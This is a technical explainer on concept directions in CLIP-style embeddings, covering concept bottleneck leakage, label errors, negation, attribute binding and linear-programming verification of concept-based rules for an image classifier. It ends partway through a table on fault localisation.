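This works because random scores can preserve the whole embedding. Suppose an embedding has two coordinates, $a_1$ and $a_2$, and someone computes two arbitrary scores from them:

$$c_1 = 0.6\,a_1 + 0.8\,a_2, \qquad c_2 = 0.8\,a_1 - 0.6\,a_2$$

The original coordinates are easy to recover:

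$$a_1 = 0.6\,c_1 + 0.8\,c_2, \qquad a_2 = 0.8\,c_1 - 0.6\,c_2$$

A linear classifier trained on $c_1$ and $c_2$ can therefore do anything that one trained on $a_1$ and $a_2$ can do, whether or not the scores are named "wheels" and "ears".

The general argument has the same form. Suppose that all embeddings of length $d$ lie in a flat subspace of only $m$ dimensions, so that $a = Uz$, where the columns of $U$ span the subspace and $z$ has $m$ entries. A random matrix $P$ with $K$ rows gives $K$ scores, $c = Pa = PUz$. If $K$ is at least $m$, then $PU$ almost surely has full column rank, and

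$$a = U(PU)^{\dagger}c$$

where $\dagger$ marks the pseudoinverse. The final classifier can absorb this formula into its weights. Real embeddings don't lie exactly in a flat subspace. But if they lie near a curved surface of $m$ dimensions, the number of random scores needed to preserve the distances between them grows in proportion to $m$ and only logarithmically with $d$. In the experiments, the error in reconstructing the embeddings fell steadily as the number of random vectors grew.

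Results on CUB fit this explanation. When Saralajew and colleagues trained classifiers on people's labels for individual images, the best one identified the species 37.5% of the time, while concept bottleneck models commonly report over 70%. Each image had only one annotator, and a model may detect differences of degree that a yes-or-no label loses, so the concepts themselves could support accuracy above 37.5%. But the accuracy recoverable from a network's concept scores fell from 72% to 43% when the network was restricted to small local patches. Much of the extra accuracy therefore seems to come from information spread over the whole image.

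Limiting each prediction to a few concepts keeps random scores from encoding a whole embedding, but the class can still leak in through the concept labels. *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations* (2026) replaced every concept name in the model VLG-CBM with meaningless text, and gives examples that the model still classified correctly from one or two "concepts". VLG-CBM labels its training images using Grounding DINO, a detector that finds objects matching a text, and searches each image only for the concepts listed for that image's class. Any nonsense phrase that the detector matches to something in the image therefore becomes a marker of the class.

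Another remedy is to remove the trained final classifier. In *Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models*, Shi, Yan and colleagues (2026) compute concept scores for the image and for each class name, then choose the class whose scores best match the image's. After training on the target dataset, accuracy was on average 3.94% below CLIP's. Removing the classifier removes one way for the model to bypass the concepts, but the image labels still come from an object detector, so its mistakes can carry over into the concepts.

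### What happens when CLIP supplies the labels

Measuring such mistakes requires images whose concepts are known exactly. Schmalwasser and colleagues used Elements, a synthetic dataset of simple objects, each with a shape, a colour and a texture. They trained a small network to recognise the objects, froze it, and learned a direction for each concept from several sources of labels. They then used two classifiers to predict which of 36 kinds of object an image showed. One was trained on the concept scores as usual, and the other applied the true rule for turning concepts into classes, so it could succeed only if the scores were right.

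| Source of concept labels | Concept accuracy | Accuracy, trained classifier | Accuracy, true rule | Cosine with reference direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True labels, 25% flipped at random | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.02 |
| CLIP | 0.56 | 0.99 | 0.54 | 0.05 |
| DINOv3 | 0.58 | 1.00 | 0.78 | 0.05 |
| Grounding DINO | 0.85 | 1.00 | 0.04 | 0.02 |

DINOv3 is an image encoder from Meta, used here with a text encoder. The trained classifier was nearly perfect in every row, so its accuracy can't distinguish good directions from bad ones, but the true rule clearly does.

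Agreement with the training labels is also a poor guide. The directions trained on CLIP's labels matched those labels 79% of the time, compared with 75% for the directions trained on randomly flipped labels, but they were much further from the truth. Concept accuracy can mislead too, because each object has only one shape, one colour and one texture, so a detector that rarely finds anything is right about most concepts. Grounding DINO struggled to detect the concepts, which probably explains how it could have a concept accuracy of 0.85 but score only 0.04. CLIP's 0.54 is far above the 0.03 expected from guessing. Its scores may have ranked the concepts fairly well even where they were wrong about which were present, and a strength predicate depends only on the ranking.

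A direction trained with correct labels can fail in the same way if its training images differ from those the rule will apply to. Schmalwasser and colleagues also trained directions on correctly labelled abstract patterns. Concept accuracy was 0.98 on the patterns but 0.77 on the objects, and the true rule scored 0.21. Held-out labels should therefore come from the kind of image the rule will apply to. Where no such labels exist, one can train a classifier to distinguish the training images from the new ones, which requires no concept labels for the new images. The better the classifier separated the two sets, the more concept accuracy tended to fall, with correlations of over 0.9 on Elements and over 0.85 on a comparison with CUB.

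### Why random errors cancel and systematic ones don't

It may seem odd that flipping a quarter of the labels did so little harm. The reason is easiest to see with least squares. Let $a$ be the network's activations for an image, $c$ the true label, $\tilde c$ the label used in training, and $\delta = \tilde c - c$ the error. The fitted vector $\tilde w$ minimises the average of $(w\cdot a - \tilde c)^2$. Setting the gradient to zero gives

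$$\Sigma\,\tilde w = \mathbb{E}[a\,\tilde c], \qquad \Sigma = \mathbb{E}[a a^\top]$$

With true labels, the same step gives $\Sigma\, w^* = \mathbb{E}[a\,c]$. Subtracting one equation from the other leaves

$$\tilde w = w^* + \Sigma^{-1}\,\mathbb{E}[a\,\delta]$$

The errors matter only to the extent that they correlate with something in the activations, not because of their size alone. Schmalwasser and colleagues prove the matching condition for a wider family of models that includes logistic regression.

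Suppose a network has two activations, one for boats and one for water, each 1 if the thing is present and -1 if it is absent. All four combinations are equally common, so $\Sigma$ is the identity matrix. With true labels of 1 and -1 for "boat", the fit gives $w^* = (1, 0)$. If the labeller also marks a boat whenever there is water, its only mistake is the empty lake, with activations $(-1, 1)$ and an error of 2. Averaged over the four kinds of image, $\mathbb{E}[a\,\delta]$ is $(-0.5, 0.5)$, so $\tilde w = (0.5, 0.5)$. The learned direction weights boats and water equally, and an empty lake gets the same score as a boat on dry land. More images of the same kind would not help, because the labeller would make the same mistake on every empty lake.

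If the labeller instead flips each label with probability $p$, whatever the image shows, the average label for an image is

$$(1-p)\,c - p\,c = (1-2p)\,c$$

and therefore $\tilde w = (1-2p)\,w^*$. With a quarter of the labels flipped, $\tilde w = (0.5, 0)$, which is half as long but points the same way, and cosine similarity ignores length. In a finite sample the flips also add some noise, which shrinks as the number of images grows.

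CLIP's errors are unlikely to be random in this sense, since they depend on what is in the picture. The same derivation applies to the alignment map, which is also a least-squares fit to CLIP's output. Schmalwasser and colleagues found that the errors of CLIP, DINOv3 and Grounding DINO correlated significantly with a network's activations, both on Elements and for the first 50 concepts of CUB. Random flips produced no more significant correlations than expected by chance. On CUB, some of the apparent errors may be mistakes in the human labels, which are unreliable. The average correlation also doesn't rank the labellers well, since it was lowest for Grounding DINO, whose directions did worst under the true rule.

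### How far the Elements result carries over

Images in Elements show coloured shapes on a white background, which makes them very different from the photographs CLIP was trained on. Schmalwasser and colleagues attribute Grounding DINO's failures to this difference. The concept accuracy of 0.56 therefore does not indicate how well CLIP recognises wheels in a photograph.

Evidence from real images is more favourable to CLIP but supports the same conclusion. *Improving Concept Alignment in Vision-Language Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) found that CLIP's concept accuracy was relatively low even where classification accuracy was high. Adding a few human labels raised concept accuracy by 18.63% on RIVAL10 and by 39.1% on CUB, which suggests that the fine details of birds in CUB are harder for CLIP than the wheels and ears in RIVAL10. Debole and colleagues compared three kinds of bottleneck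 model on three datasets and found that labels from vision-language models sometimes differed clearly from experts' labels, even when the experts had written the concept descriptions. The bottleneck models often predicted the right class from poor concepts.

In the last column of the table, the cosine with the reference direction was near zero for CLIP, but also for the randomly flipped labels, whose directions were 98% accurate. Two very different directions can give the same scores if they differ only where the activations never vary. For example, if the third coordinate of every embedding is 0, then $(1, 0, 0)$ and $(1, 0, 10)$ have the same dot product with every image, but their cosine similarity is only 0.1. A small cosine between a text direction and a CAV for the same concept is therefore not enough to reject the text direction, and it is better to compare the scores that the two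 give to the same images.

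## What happens when concepts overlap, are negated or depend on arrangement?

Pictures that show wings often show sky as well, so a direction for "wings" may also contain some sky. Suppose the true directions are perpendicular: wings add (1, 0) to an image's embedding, and sky adds (0, 1). Of 100 images, 50 show wings. Sky appears in 40 of those 50 but in only 10 of the others. A common way to get a direction from labelled images is to take the average embedding of the images with the concept and subtract the average of the images without it. For wings this gives

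$$(1,\ 0.8) - (0,\ 0.2) = (1,\ 0.6)$$

and for sky it gives (0.6, 1). The cosine between these two vectors is 0.88, although the true directions are perpendicular.

Joint regression avoids the problem by predicting the embedding from both labels at once. In effect, it compares images that have the same sky label. Both among images with sky and among images without it, those with wings differ from those without wings by exactly (1, 0). The regression therefore recovers (1, 0) for wings and (0, 1) for sky.

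Text directions may have the same fault, even though they don't come from labelled images. In Nguyen and colleagues' simplified model of CLIP's training, a concept's text embedding points from the average of all images towards the average of images with that caption. If captions mention wings whenever they are visible, the text direction for wings is (1, 0.8) − (0.5, 0.5) = (0.5, 0.3), which is parallel to (1, 0.6).

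Real datasets contain such mixtures. When Bhalla and colleagues applied SpLiCE to the class "woman" in CIFAR-100, "swimwear" and "bra" were among the ten most common concepts. At least 70 of the 600 images showed women in bikinis, in underwear or partly undressed. A direction for "woman" learned from these pictures would partly be a direction for swimwear.

Co-occurrence may also explain part of an older result. Crabbé, Rodríguez and colleagues (2023), in *Interpreting CLIP*, took the main directions that a zero-shot ImageNet classifier uses and counted how many of 1,197 labelled concepts each one could detect. Each direction detected between 3 and 16 concepts on average, depending on the encoder. Nobody had chosen these directions to represent a particular concept, so text directions may be less mixed, though one that detects wheels well may still detect other things.

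### Separating concepts that occur together

Zhou and Gerych (2026), in *ConceptBasis*, applied joint regression to 256 concepts in THINGS, a collection of photographs of objects. The regression needs a label for every concept on every image, and they used Gemma 4, a generative model from Google, to produce these labels. Gemma first listed visible properties of 18,211 training images. Zhou and Gerych merged phrases such as "fuzzy", "furry" and "hairy" and kept the 256 most common concepts. Gemma then labelled each concept as present or absent in every image. This second pass found 22.5 properties per image, compared with only 8.2 in the first, and the regression would have treated any property missing from the first list as absent. Both passes also gave Gemma the object's name, so some labels may reflect general information about the object rather than what the picture shows.

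With the centred embeddings as the rows of $Z$ and the centred labels as the rows of $Y$, the directions are the rows of

$$B = \left(\frac{Y^\top Y}{n} + \alpha I\right)^{-1}\frac{Y^\top Z}{n}$$

rescaled to length 1. The inverse corrects for the correlations between labels. The penalty $\alpha$ keeps the result stable when labels are rare or nearly always occur together, but it leaves a little of the overlap. With the paper's value of 0.01, the wings and sky directions in the example would have a cosine of 0.07.

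Two concept directions can overlap even when they are estimated perfectly, because the encoder itself may represent the concepts with overlapping directions. Zhou and Gerych therefore trained two small networks, called adapters, to map SigLIP 2's image and text embeddings into a new 256-dimensional space. They trained the adapters with the usual contrastive loss plus a penalty on the squared cosine between every pair of directions.

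They measured overlap as the root mean square of those cosines. To test whether the directions can be combined by addition, they took ten attributes of an image, summed the ten concept scores for each of 278 images of objects absent from training, and checked whether the original image ranked in the top five.

| Training of the adapters | How the directions were estimated | Overlap | Right image in top five |
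|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive loss only | Group means | .171 | .572 |
| Contrastive loss only | Joint regression | .111 | .575 |
| Contrastive loss only | Joint regression, then made exactly perpendicular | 0 | .657 |
| With penalty on group-mean directions | Group means | .124 | .620 |
| With penalty on regression directions (ConceptBasis) | Joint regression | .057 | .728 |

Better estimates alone hardly improved retrieval. Making the directions perpendicular afterwards gave only about half of ConceptBasis's gain, probably because the embeddings still mixed the concepts. Adapters trained directly on the retrieval task reached .822 with an overlap of .104, so low overlap isn't the only thing that matters. Ordinary image-caption matching stayed almost the same throughout.

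Group means predicted single concepts better than ConceptBasis, with an AUROC of .907 compared with .868. This makes sense because sky is evidence of wings, and a group-mean direction uses it. That helps when searching for pictures that probably show wings, but testing whether a classifier relies on wings, or editing wings without changing the sky, requires the cleaner ConceptBasis direction even though it scores worse. A direction can therefore get a higher AUROC on ordinary photographs because it contains other concepts. Joint regression also controls only for the 256 concepts in its dictionary, so its directions can still contain others.

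### Why SpLiCE misses concepts that are present

On the same test, SpLiCE had an AUROC of .536, barely above chance. It describes each embedding with only a few words, so one word can make a related one unnecessary. For a picture of a tiger, it gave weight to "tiger" and "wildlife" but none to "animal", and for a strawberry, it gave none to "fruit". On average, the exact word for a concept had zero weight in 92.7% of the images that showed the concept, and 41 of the 174 words tested had zero weight in every such image.

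These zeros account for almost the whole result. Suppose a word has a positive weight in 7.3% of the images with the concept and in none of the others. Counting ties as half, the AUROC is

$$0.073 + 0.927 \times 0.5 = 0.5365$$

So SpLiCE must rarely have given weight to words for absent concepts. A positive weight is good evidence that a concept is present, but a zero is very weak evidence that it is absent. The comparison with ConceptBasis is also uneven, since SpLiCE used an older encoder and wasn't trained on THINGS.

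### Negation

CLIP's similarity scores for the caption "no person" mostly reflect the word "person". Alshehri, Yang and colleagues tested this on COCO photographs in *Similarity Is Not Logic* (2026). When a caption named an object, images that showed it outscored images that didn't 88% of the time. When "no" was added, images without the object should have scored higher, but they did so only 11.2% of the time, close to the 12% expected if CLIP ignored "no". For versions of CLIP fine-tuned on negated or reordered captions, the figure was between 9.3% and 19.0%.

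The embedding of a caption with two concepts behaves much like an average of the two concepts' embeddings. The researchers split the embedding of a caption mentioning A and B into a part built from the embeddings of "A" and "B" and a remainder. The first part weighted A and B about equally, whichever logical word the caption used. The remainder held some information about that word, but too little to change most rankings, and for "neither A nor B" it pointed in the wrong direction.

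Their remedy keeps the logic outside the encoder. It computes a separate similarity $s$ for each concept and converts it to a number between 0 and 1:

$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta(s-\mu)}}$$

For a concept that should be absent, the method uses $1-p$, where $p$ is the concept's score. For "A and B", it takes the harmonic mean of the two scores, so an image with scores of 0.86 and 0.14 gets 0.24, where an ordinary average would give 0.5. The method then adjusts the original similarity by the amount the logic changes the score, so captions without logical words keep their original similarity.

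The method raised the score of SigLIP 2, a recent encoder, from 65.0% to 90.7% on FACTOR-Bench, where the choice is often between captions that differ only in their logic (chance is 50%). On NegBench, a four-choice test of negation, its score rose from 27.2% to 65.2%.

An analyst who wants to specify "no wheels" should therefore take the direction for "wheels" and require a low score. The cut-off for a low score is fairly crude, because the method uses one value of $\mu$ for all concepts (0.22 for CLIP and 0.05 for SigLIP 2), although some phrases lie closer to images in general than others. The method also depends on how well the encoder detects each concept. With CLIP, accuracy on FACTOR-Bench was 90.4% where detection was good and 76.0% where it was poor.

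### Which object has which colour

A picture of a red car beside a blue dog contains the same objects and colours as a picture of a blue car beside a red dog. Kang, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Is CLIP ideal?*, argue that no space like CLIP's can represent the difference properly. They ask what an ideal space of unit vectors, compared by cosine similarity, would have to do:

1. Place images closer to captions that name their objects than to other captions, and place images of the same object close together.
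2. Distinguish which attribute belongs to which object.
3. Distinguish where objects are and how they stand in relation to each other.
4. Place a caption far from its negation, and an image far from captions that deny what it shows.

They claim that a space that meets the first condition can't meet any of the others. The main step concerns images with two objects, $x$ and $y$. Such an image should be close to both objects and far from everything else. If the embeddings of all objects roughly cancel when added together, the best position is the rescaled sum

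$$i(x,y) = \frac{i(x)+i(y)}{\|i(x)+i(y)\|}$$

Giving $x$ an attribute $a$, such as red, should move its embedding only slightly, towards the text embedding of that attribute:

$$i(x_a) = (1-\delta)\,i(x) + p\,t(a)$$

If red is equally typical of cars and dogs, $p$ is the same for both. Write $q$ for the corresponding number for blue, $t(b)$. The picture of a red car and a blue dog then lies in the direction of

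$$(1-\delta)\big(i(x)+i(y)\big) + p\,t(a) + q\,t(b)$$

The blue car and the red dog give exactly the same sum, so the two pictures get the same embedding.

The proof is weakest at its first step, where it places an image at the best possible point, although the condition only requires the image to be closer to its own objects than to others. An encoder could add one more coordinate to both image and caption embeddings, with the value 0.1 for a red car with a blue dog and -0.1 for a blue car with a red dog. Captions that name a single object would have 0 there. Before rescaling, the right caption would score 0.02 higher than the wrong one, and the ranking of single objects would not change. Lo (2026), in *The Limits of Binding in Dual Encoders*, restates the requirements for retrieval and binding and shows that suitable embeddings exist. The impossibility therefore holds for embeddings that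 are plain sums, which CLIP's resemble, but not for every dual encoder.

Lo gives another reason why trained encoders fail, which is that training hardly rewards them for binding attributes to objects. In a simplified contrastive loss with one wrong caption per image, an encoder that ignores the pairing loses at most about

$$(\pi + \pi_{impl})\log 2$$

Here $\pi$ is how often training deliberately uses the swapped caption as the wrong one, and $\pi_{impl}$ is how often a random caption contains the same objects and attributes by chance. If these cases together make up one in 10,000 examples, ignoring which attribute goes with which object adds only about 0.00007 to the loss. Lo also measured the text encoders of 18 models and found that captions with swapped colours were 25% to 35% as far apart as they could have been, given how close both were to a neutral list of the same words. NegCLIP,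 which was fine-tuned on swapped captions, had the highest percentage.

Kang and colleagues propose replacing the single vector with a grid of similarities between every word of the caption and every patch of the image, which a small network converts into a score. They replace the rows for words such as "left of" with fixed random numbers, because the similarities for those words contain little useful information. Trained on COCO images, the network raised CLIP's accuracy from 63.1% to 95.7% on a test of object colours (chance is 50%) and from 30.5% to 63.7% on What's Up, a test of spatial relations (chance is 25%). But accuracy on flower species fell from 67.7% to 43.7%. In tests by Alshehri and colleagues, the method was also worse than a smaller CLIP at finding COCO photographs from their captions. And because it scores a caption and an image together, it doesn't provide a concept direction.

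### How the newest encoders score

Delisle and Perona (2026), in *CompoSET*, made 80 detailed scenes with an image generator and edited them into 1,776 pairs of images that differ in one respect, such as the colour of a tin. To pass, an encoder must give both correct image-caption pairs a higher similarity than both incorrect ones. Random scoring would pass one time in six (16.7%). All 22 dual encoders did worse than that, and the best, a version of SigLIP 2, passed 13.9% of the time. They failed mainly on spatial relations, quantities, and most actions and states.

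The colour edits show the difference between detecting an attribute and assigning it to an object. When the edit changed one object's colour, the encoders' pass rates ranged from 17.2% to 52.4%. When the edit swapped the colours of two objects, 21 of the 22 encoders passed at most 5.8% of the time. The exception, DreamLIP, was trained on detailed machine-written captions and passed 18.6% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.6, a generative model that Anthropic has since replaced, passed 42.5% of a sample of 200 pairs, but it returned answers rather than embeddings.

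The very low scores on swaps show that encoders are barely sensitive to a swap. Delisle and Perona also take them as a sign that encoders score the wrong assignment higher, but the scores don't establish this. A simpler explanation is that an encoder gives one caption a slightly higher similarity with both images. Such an encoder always fails this test, whichever pairing it favours. The two images are nearly identical, so this small difference could easily outweigh the effect of the edit.

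Training may still improve this. *No Hard Negatives Required* describes a method that mainly improves attribute binding, without the deliberately wrong captions that NegCLIP needs.

### Left, right and numbers

An encoder that fails on "left of" may have lost the spatial information, or it may have kept it in a form that captions can't retrieve. *Discarded or Unreachable?* (Mostajabdaveh and Zhou, 2026) separates the two cases for ten encoders, three of them versions of SigLIP 2. One test paired each two-object photograph from What's Up with its mirror image and checked which one better matched a caption about left or right. After adjustment for a general tendency to score unflipped photographs higher, the correct image matched better 47% to 51% of the time, which is chance.

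They then took half the difference between the two embeddings,

$$z^- = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(z(I) - z(FI)\big)$$

where $FI$ is the mirror image of $I$. Everything the two have in common cancels. A linear classifier trained on $z^-$ told left from right with 77% to 99% accuracy on new pairs of objects. So the embeddings do have a direction for this, but it is almost perpendicular to the difference between captions with "left" and captions with "right". A search through a million captions found a pair that worked for only one of the ten encoders, with about 68% accuracy.

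For pictures like these, a direction learned from labelled photographs would work where a text direction fails. This doesn't extend to cluttered photographs, where a linear classifier on the whole embedding scored only 48% to 53%. An encoder has to condense the features of many patches into one vector, and the information seems to get lost in that step. In a more controlled test with cut-out objects on a plain background, the vector showed almost perfectly whether the objects were side by side or one above the other, but for nine of the ten encoders it hardly showed which object was in which position.

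One fix uses the image patches to compute where the objects are, then stores the result next to the usual embedding. In a search over 118,287 images, it raised left-right accuracy from 51–53% to 81–96%.

Counting has had less attention, but the failures on quantity in CompoSET suggest that newer encoders still share CLIP's weakness at it.

### What captions leave out

Part of the cause is that people seldom mention position, number or absence in captions. In *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics*, Kamath, Hessel and colleagues (2026) searched LAION-2B, a public collection of captioned web images, for words about each and checked samples by hand. They estimate that 0.1% of captions describe a visible spatial relation, 0.1% a negation and 1.7% a count. By comparison, the word "black" appears in 3.2%. Someone captioning a picture of a cat and a dog will write "a cat and a dog" without saying which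 is on the left or which animals are absent, because nobody asked for those details.

Collecting more captions of the same kind leaves the same gaps, and Kamath and colleagues found that neither more data nor larger models produced these skills by default. Two newer datasets asked people for details, and their instructions produced two to three times as many statements about number and position as COCO's did for the same images. Fine-tuning on data collected this way improved models. Mostajabdaveh and Zhou had less success with left and right. They trained 24 small CLIP models from scratch, some with only relational captions, and fine-tuned others on 256,000 pairs, but the models still could not reliably match captions to the correct side.

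Captions also omit ordinary features. Few people mention a truck's wheels, so many captions that do mention wheels may come with close-ups or advertisements. This probably does less harm, because wheels mostly look much the same on different objects. Kamath and colleagues point out that colours are easier to learn for the same reason.

### Words written in the picture

Captions often repeat words visible in an image, such as those on a sign or book cover, so training probably rewards an image encoder for recognising written words. Bhalla and colleagues found that SpLiCE's description of one COCO photograph included the text on a sign. They conclude that CLIP prioritises text over objects, but one image is weak evidence for this. The possibility still matters for any text direction, because a shop window with the word "wheels" painted on it might score well for wheels even if it shows none.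 To test for this, one can add the word to pictures without the concept and cover any writing in pictures that show the concept.

### Which concepts fit in one direction

A direction gives each image one number, so it can only represent a property that is true or false of the image as a whole, or true to some degree, such as "contains wheels". "Left of" is not such a property, because a picture with a mug to the left of a bowl also has a bowl to the right of the mug, and would have to score high for both "left of" and "right of". The What's Up photographs avoid this problem because only one object of each pair moves. The full sentence "a mug to the left of a bowl" is true or false of a picture, but the encoders score at chance on sentences like it.

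Text directions are therefore best suited to objects, their parts, materials, colours, textures and kinds of scene, as long as someone has tested them on images where the concept appears without the things that usually accompany it. "Red car" is safe when the car is the only prominent object. In a busier scene, it would be better to find the car first and then score that part of the image for "red". Rules about position or number need another method, such as patch features, an object detector or, for simple pictures, a direction learned from labelled examples.

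## How can concept directions state and check a rule for an image classifier?

Wheels and ears are parts of objects, which text directions represent fairly well, so the truck rule is a reasonable first case. Mangal and colleagues designed a small formal language, $\mathrm{Con_{spec}}$, for writing such rules exactly. It has two basic statements: the strength predicate $p > q$, written $>(x, p, q)$ for an image $x$, and $predict(x, c)$, which is true if the classifier assigns $x$ to class $c$. An engineer combines them with "not", "and" and "or". Since "if A, then B" means "not A, or B", this is enough to write the truck rule:

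$$predict(x, truck) \;\Rightarrow\; >(x, wheels, ears)$$

The language has no basic statement that a concept is present. Mangal and colleagues define presence through comparisons instead:

$$hasCon(x, p) \;:=\; \bigwedge_{q \neq p} >(x, p, q)$$

Under this definition, an image has wheels if the concept "wheels" ranks above every other concept on the list. This allows only one concept per image, because "wheels" and "metallic" can't each rank above the other. The researchers therefore usually compare a concept only with those that are irrelevant to the image, which someone has to choose beforehand. With that restriction, rules can also go from concepts to classes. For example, if the classes are cat, dog, bird, car and truck, one rule is that the classifier must label any image with "metallic" and "wheels" but not "ears" as a car or a truck.

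Whether a rule is true depends on the classifier, the image and a function $rep$ that gives the strength of each concept in each image. For a separate vision model, Mangal and colleagues use the alignment map, so that $rep(p)(x) = \cos(W f_{enc}(x) + b,\, v_p)$. The rule language also allows any other measure of strength, including another neural network. A classifier satisfies a rule on a set of images $B$ if the rule is true for every image in $B$. Because this allows no exceptions, it is much stricter than requiring a high satisfaction probability.

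### From the whole network to its last layer

A proof about every image in $B$ would seem to require reasoning about millions of parameters, in both the classifier and CLIP. The alignment map already makes CLIP's image encoder unnecessary. Mangal and colleagues then prove that the classifier's own encoder can go too:

$$(f, rep, B) \models e \iff (f_{head}, \widehat{rep}, f_{enc}(B)) \models e$$

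The symbol $\models$ means "satisfies", $e$ is any rule in the language, and $\widehat{rep}$ computes concept strengths from an embedding. Both basic statements have the same truth value on either side because the class and the concept strengths are computed from the same embedding. "Not", "and" and "or" only combine truth values, so the same holds for every rule built from them. In the ResNet18 that the researchers studied, the head is a single linear layer with 512 inputs and ten outputs.

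However, nobody knows how to mathematically describe $f_{enc}(B)$, the set of embeddings that images in $B$ produce, so in practice one checks a simpler region of the embedding space. If the region contains all of $f_{enc}(B)$, a proof for the region also covers the images in $B$. But a counterexample is a list of 512 numbers that may not be the embedding of any image.

### The check as a linear program

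To prove a rule, one searches for an exception to it. For the truck rule, a solver looks for an embedding $z$ that meets three conditions. It lies in the chosen region, the head classifies it as a truck, and ears are stronger than wheels:

$$l_i \le z_i \le u_i \quad\text{for every coordinate } i$$

$$A_{truck}\cdot z + a_{truck} \;\ge\; A_k\cdot z + a_k \quad\text{for every other class } k$$

$$\cos(Wz + b,\, v_{ears}) \;>\; \cos(Wz + b,\, v_{wheels})$$

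Here $A_k$ and $a_k$ are the head's weights and offset for class $k$. If no such $z$ exists, the rule holds throughout the region.

The third condition isn't linear as it stands, but both cosines divide by the length of $Wz + b$, which cancels. With concept directions of length 1, what remains is

$$(Wz + b)\cdot(v_{ears} - v_{wheels}) > 0$$

All three conditions are now linear in $z$, so finding a solution is a linear program, which solvers handle quickly even with hundreds of variables. This depends on the rule comparing two concepts and on the head being linear. If the rule instead required a cosine of at least 0.4 for wheels, the length of $z$ would stay in the inequality and the problem would no longer be linear. A head with several layers would need a more powerful solver.

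Mangal and colleagues also measure how badly a rule can fail by finding the largest value $\varepsilon$ that the left-hand side of the last inequality reaches in the region.

A two-dimensional case shows the whole procedure. Suppose the embedding is $(z_1, z_2)$, the alignment map leaves it unchanged, and the head predicts "truck" when $z_1$ is at least $z_2$. Let the direction for wheels be $(1, 0)$ and the direction for ears $(0.6, 0.8)$. The violation is then

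$$(0.6\,z_1 + 0.8\,z_2) - z_1 = 0.8\,z_2 - 0.4\,z_1$$

so the rule holds for a truck only if $z_2$ is less than half of $z_1$. Over the unit square, the worst truck is at $(1, 1)$, where the violation is 0.4, and the rule fails. If $z_1$ is between 0.8 and 1 and $z_2$ is between 0 and 0.3, the worst case is $(0.8, 0.3)$. There the violation is $0.24 - 0.32 = -0.08$, which is negative, so the rule holds everywhere in this smaller box.

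Here $\varepsilon$ is the difference between two cosines multiplied by the length of the mapped embedding, so a small $\varepsilon$ may just mean that the embedding is short. For example, the point $(0.1, 0.1)$ has the same cosines as $(1, 1)$ but a violation of only 0.04.

### What the solver found

Mangal and colleagues applied this to the ResNet18 trained on RIVAL10, with CLIP supplying the concept directions. They checked only strength predicates that held for more than 95% of the training images, and they tried three ways of choosing the region for a class such as "truck":

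- They took all the images that the model classifies as trucks, and recorded the smallest and largest value of each coordinate. These values are the sides of a box.
- They did the same with only the correctly classified trucks.
- They split the trucks into groups with similar patterns of neuron activity and gave each group its own box. This produced 11 boxes for trucks and 10 for cars.

The solver, SCIP, took at most a few seconds per rule. For trucks, "rectangular over patterned" had the smallest violation, while "wheels over coloured eyes" had a large one. Different grouped boxes satisfied different rules. Two of the truck boxes and one of the car boxes had no violations, but each contained only one point, so a proof about it is no more than a test on one image. Mangal and colleagues conclude that proofs are possible for models of this size, but that the properties hold only in small regions.

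Violations were lower in the second kind of box than in the first, and lowest in the grouped boxes. The researchers take this as a sign that the tighter boxes better capture the inputs on which the model behaves correctly. This is weak evidence, because shrinking a box can never raise the maximum violation inside it, for any model.

Mangal and colleagues also checked CLIP itself as a classifier, using its zero-shot head, where the length of the embedding cancels in the same way. Here each box was centred on the average embedding of a class and extended a fixed number of standard deviations in every coordinate. The solver found a counterexample to every rule. The violations were around 0.3 when the boxes extended a quarter of a standard deviation and grew to about 6 when they extended two. Two cosines can differ by at most 2, so the figure of 6 partly reflects the length of the embeddings.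 They suggest checking a softer rule that tolerates small violations.

### Why the proofs fail

According to Mangal and colleagues, the violations often came from noise in the region, meaning points that no image produces. In the two-dimensional case, suppose two photographs of trucks have embeddings $(0.2, 0.05)$ and $(1, 0.4)$. Both satisfy the truck rule, but the smallest box that contains them also contains $(0.4, 0.4)$, which the head classifies as a truck and which violates the rule by 0.16. The solver can combine a low $z_1$ from one photograph with a high $z_2$ from the other, and 512 coordinates allow vastly more of these combinations.

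Boxes based on standard deviations have the opposite problem. If CLIP's 512 coordinates were independent and normally distributed, only about one image in 20 billion would lie within two standard deviations of the average in all of them. Real coordinates are correlated, so the true share is higher, but such a box may still contain very few actual trucks. The researchers tested only the centre of these boxes, by generating pictures from the average embedding. The pictures for cars had recognisable car features.

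One tighter shape is the set of all weighted averages of the embeddings of real images, but proving the rule over that set would add nothing to testing it on the images. Once the embedding's length cancels, "wheels over ears" is a linear inequality, so if it holds for every image, it also holds for every weighted average of them. A proof adds information only for embeddings outside the set, where one has to guess which points are realistic.

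Some of the failures must be genuine. A predicate that holds for 96% of the training images is false for the other 4%. If the ResNet18 correctly classifies even one of those as a truck, that image's embedding lies in both of the larger boxes, so no proof can succeed. The image is then a real photograph that breaks the rule, and an engineer would learn more from looking at it than from the solver's counterexample.

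### What a successful proof would establish

A proof of the truck rule is about the classifier's head, the alignment map and the vectors that CLIP's text encoder returns for certain captions. If the direction for "wheels" mostly responds to roads, the proved rule is mostly about roads too. Mangal and colleagues describe the verification as sound only relative to the chosen measure of concept strength, and would not attempt it for concepts that CLIP represents badly.

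The vision model's encoder is another source of error. If it gives a picture of a cat an embedding typical of trucks, the rule can hold even though the picture shows no wheels. When Hu and colleagues slightly altered photographs so that the same ResNet18 mistook them for trucks, most of the strength predicates for trucks held for the altered images.

The rule also doesn't require the head to use wheels. Mangal and colleagues say a model that satisfies the rule predicts "truck" for the right reasons, but the head might respond to something else that usually appears with wheels.

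### Locating faults with statistics

Hu and colleagues, some of whom were also in the first group, worked with the rates at which images satisfy the predicates instead of looking for proofs. They kept the same ResNet18, dataset and alignment map. One aim was to find out whether a mistake comes from the encoder or the head.

The test applies to images that the ResNet18 gets wrong and CLIP gets right. It maps the ResNet18's embedding into CLIP's space and classifies it with CLIP's class captions. A wrong result counts as an encoder error, because the embedding itself seems to be faulty, and a right result counts as a head error. The ResNet18 misclassified 163 test images. CLIP classified 145 of them correctly, and the test counted 61 of those as encoder errors and 84 as head errors.

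To validate the test, they deliberately damaged the network by randomizing the weights of some neurons, then checked where the test located the fault.

| Damaged part | Encoder errors | Head errors |
|---|---|---|
| None | 61 | 84 |
| Two neurons in each convolutional layer of the encoder | 4,271 | 405 |
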